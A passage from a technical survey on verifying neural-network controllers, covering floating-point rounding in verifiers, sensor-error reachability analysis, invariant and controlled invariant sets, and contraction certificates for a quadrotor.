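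For interval bound propagation, outward rounding can also cover the controller's rounding, because a rounded result always lies between the rounded-down and rounded-up ones. This works only if the verifier repeats the controller's operations in the same order and format. Order matters because (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) can round differently. *Relational Abstract Domains for the Detection of Floating-Point Run-Time Errors* points out that an analysis in a different format from the program's is unsound, and that compilers may do part of a calculation more precisely than the programmer specified. Affine bounds cancel terms algebraically that the program computes and rounds one by one, so outward rounding makes them sound for the network in exact arithmetic, but the deployed network needs an additional error bound.

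Without outward rounding, even the interval rule for increasing functions, which evaluates only the endpoints, can fail. The activation function x/(1 + |x|) increases everywhere in exact arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that in 32-bit arithmetic it equals 0.9375 at x = 15 but about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003. A verifier that applies the rule to [14, 15.000003] would compute an upper bound of about 0.93749994, which is below the function's value at 15.

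*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) warned that floating-point errors can invalidate the guarantees of network verifiers, including those of CROWN if an attacker is allowed to change the network. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) measured how serious the problem is for image classifiers, using a certifier that calculates exactly and has itself been formally verified, so any false certificate had to come from rounding in the network.

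He found false certificates for all three 32-bit networks he tested, but only for image changes of size 0.00000004 to 0.000002. At the usual sizes of 0.141 to 0.3, he found none for any test image. However, an attacker who controls the weights can make the rounding errors about a million times larger while leaving the network almost unchanged in exact arithmetic. In networks altered this way, he showed that between 0.25% and 7.9% of the certificates at the usual sizes were false, although accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

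Murray solves this by bounding how much the floating-point output can differ from the exact one anywhere in the input region, and requiring the safety margin to be larger by that amount. The check takes milliseconds per image and loses relatively few certificates. It covers relu networks but not sigmoid or tanh networks, because evaluating those functions itself involves rounding.

A control verifier could widen the range of actions by a similar bound. In the running example, rounding changes the next state by roughly 0.0000001, negligible next to the margin of 0.1. For an ordinary trained controller with a clear margin, model error usually matters far more. Rounding is worth bounding separately when the margin is close to zero, when the controller uses a short number format, or when the network comes from an untrusted source.

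Another option is to verify the controller's actual code. Manino and colleagues tested eight general software verifiers on 912 small C programs, ranging from single activation functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave the correct verdict for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time, so this approach isn't ready for whole controllers. However, an earlier version of the benchmark led to large improvements in most of the tools between 2023 and 2024.

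*Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (2025) addresses safety over unlimited time, accounting for errors in computation, sensing and actuation together. It notes that some control strategies that have been proved safe become unsafe with even minuscule errors in their inputs or outputs, so it requires strategies to be robust to such errors. It then generates fixed-point code for the controller with enough precision to preserve the safety proof.

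### Errors in the sensors

Most of the proofs so far assume that the controller reads the true state x. A real controller receives an estimate x + e from its sensors. In the running example, the next state is then

x⁺ = x − ½(x + e) = ½x − ½e.

If the error e is at most 0.2 in size, the next state is at most 0.6, so the rule still holds, but it can fail with a larger error. A set-based verifier can account for the error by enlarging the box it passes to the network and keeping the original box for the physics.

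*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) uses a grid of states instead of a flowpipe. For each state, it computes how close the worst sequence of sensor errors could bring the system to failure, working backwards from the end of the run. For a simple controller, the method finds the worst error at each state exactly. For a neural network, it uses α,β-CROWN to bound the controller's actions over all state estimates near the true state, then assumes the worst action within those bounds.

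In one example from Lin and colleagues, an aircraft taxies at 5 metres per second and must stay within 10 metres of the runway's centreline. A network estimates its position and heading from camera images. Lin and colleagues measured the network's errors on simulated test images and chose error bounds that covered a given share of them. From its starting position, the aircraft was provably safe for 20 seconds with bounds that covered up to 99.68% of the errors. With bounds that covered 99.7%, the original controller was unsafe, but it was still safe with other values of its two gains.

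These bounds come from a sample, so they have the same weakness as VELM's ε, and they leave out 0.32% of the errors in that sample. A camera that takes ten pictures a second would take 200 during the run. If the errors in those pictures were independent, the chance that all of them stayed within the bounds would be 0.9968²⁰⁰, or about 53%. A single error outside the bounds would rarely take the aircraft off the runway, but errors are seldom independent, because glare or a worn marking can spoil many images in a row.

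In the second example, a rover drives past obstacles in the dark. Its position error can grow by 0.1 metres per second until it switches on its headlights, which resets the error to zero but uses a lot of energy. Lin and colleagues calculated how long the rover can safely drive in the dark from each state, and switched the lights on only when necessary. They simulated 10,000 runs with random errors from every state on the grid. The simulations missed many unsafe states because random errors rarely combine in the most harmful way.

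On a similar task with fixed error bounds, the set-based tool NNV produced unsafe regions 1.9 to 3.2 times as large in volume as those from the grid method. NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, while the grid method took 27 seconds on a graphics processor. NNV is a weak baseline, since it resolved none of the problems it attempted in the 2023 comparison, and a test against POLAR-Express would be more informative. The grid method is also limited to a few variables. At 100 points per variable, a 12-variable quadrotor would need 10²⁴ points. The numerical solution between grid points also has an approximation error, which a fully rigorous proof would have to bound.

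### After the last step

A flowpipe that ends at step T gives no guarantee about step T + 1. For example, if x starts in [0, 0.5], the system x⁺ = 1.01x keeps x ≤ 0.6 for 18 steps but can exceed 0.6 at step 19.

To prove safety for all time, a verifier can look for an invariant set, which the system never leaves once it is inside. The verifier checks whether the next enclosure lies inside the present one, the same test ReachECO uses to stop its analysis. If it does, and the present enclosure is safe, then the system is safe at every later reading. If the flowpipe over one control period is also safe, the system is safe between readings too.

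The next enclosure must cover the successors of every state in the current box. A tool that carries a Taylor model forward from the starting states may compute a tighter set that fits inside the current box. That isn't enough, because the tool hasn't computed the successors of the other states in the box.

Loose bounds can make this test fail even when the system is stable. In the running example, the test succeeds with affine bounds of slope ½, which shrink the box at each step. But it always fails with plain intervals, because they widen every box around zero.

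Model error makes the test harder to pass. Suppose the system starts in [−0.6, 0.6] and its next state can differ from the model's by up to ε at every step. The exact range of the next state is ±(0.3 + ε), which stays inside the box for any ε up to 0.3. The affine bounds give ±(0.45 + ε), which is enough to prove safety only for ε up to 0.15, half the model error the controller can tolerate.

**Sets that some controller can keep safe.** The test above applies to one fixed controller. A controlled invariant set requires only that each of its states has some allowed action that keeps the system in the set. Take x⁺ = 1.5x + u, where the action u is between −0.2 and 0.2. From x = 0.4, the action −0.2 leads back to 0.4. From x = 0.5, even the best action leads to 0.55, and the state keeps growing. The largest controlled invariant set is therefore [−0.4, 0.4], and a shield could use it to reject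 any action that leads outside.

In *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems*, Ye, Zhang and Xu (2026) approximate this set for models that consist of a known equation plus a neural network. They divide all the allowed states into boxes and look for one action per box that sends the whole box into the remaining boxes. If they find none, they halve the box and try again, and they discard boxes that reach a minimum width without a working action. They repeat this until a round discards nothing. The remaining boxes then form a controlled invariant set.

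For each box, Taylor bounds and CROWN enclose the next state between functions that are linear in the action. The enclosure moves as the action changes, and whether it fits inside the stored boxes can change only when one of its edges crosses the edge of a stored box. These crossings divide the infinitely many possible actions into a finite number of regions, so testing one action from each region is enough. A second procedure finds states from which no action can keep the system within its limits. A band of undecided states remains between the two sets.

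On a lane-keeping task with two state variables, the computation took less than 4 seconds with up to 1,024 divisions per variable. On a harder task, also with two variables and with a network of three 256-unit layers, the computation took 80 seconds with 1,024 divisions per variable and 34 minutes with 4,096. Finer divisions reduced the undecided band.

The lane-keeping network approximates a standard vehicle equation, with a mean squared error of 0.0000005 on test data. This average doesn't bound the largest error, so the set is invariant for the network but not necessarily for the equation or a real car. Ye and colleagues leave uncertainty to future work. A certified error bound like that of neural abstractions could address part of this problem if the method enlarged each next-state enclosure by that amount.

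A system is contracting if the distance between any two of its trajectories shrinks at a guaranteed rate. For a quadrotor with ten state variables, Harapanahalli and colleagues jointly trained a controller and a network that defines how to measure this distance. Both are certified on a region that extends 10 metres from the centre in each direction and allows roll and pitch angles up to 22.5 degrees.

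The proof encloses a 10-by-10 matrix in intervals over the region and shows that no matrix in the enclosure lets the distance grow. A known theorem reduces the number of cases to check from 2¹⁰⁰, one for each combination of interval endpoints, to 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Training used the bound as its loss and took under 11 minutes, including compilation.

The certified distance shrinks as e^(−0.1t), but it can differ from ordinary distance by a factor of up to √50, or about 7. Two runs may therefore move apart at first, and the certificate guarantees that they are closer than they started only after about 20 seconds.

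The certificate also holds only while the trajectories, and the shortest paths between them, stay inside the region. Harapanahalli and colleagues don't prove that the region is invariant, and some of their simulated runs left it before the controller brought them back. They prove instead that a run stays near a planned trajectory if there is enough room around the plan. For a quadrotor hovering level, the simplest version of this condition allows a radius of at most 0.39, because roll and pitch are limited to 0.39 radians. Dividing this radius by √50 gives 0.055, so the guarantee covers a quadrotor that starts about 5 centimetres from its planned position with no other error. A more precise calculation of the certified distance could allow a larger error, but is difficult. The controller also has no limit on its commands, so a real quadrotor might be unable to follow them.
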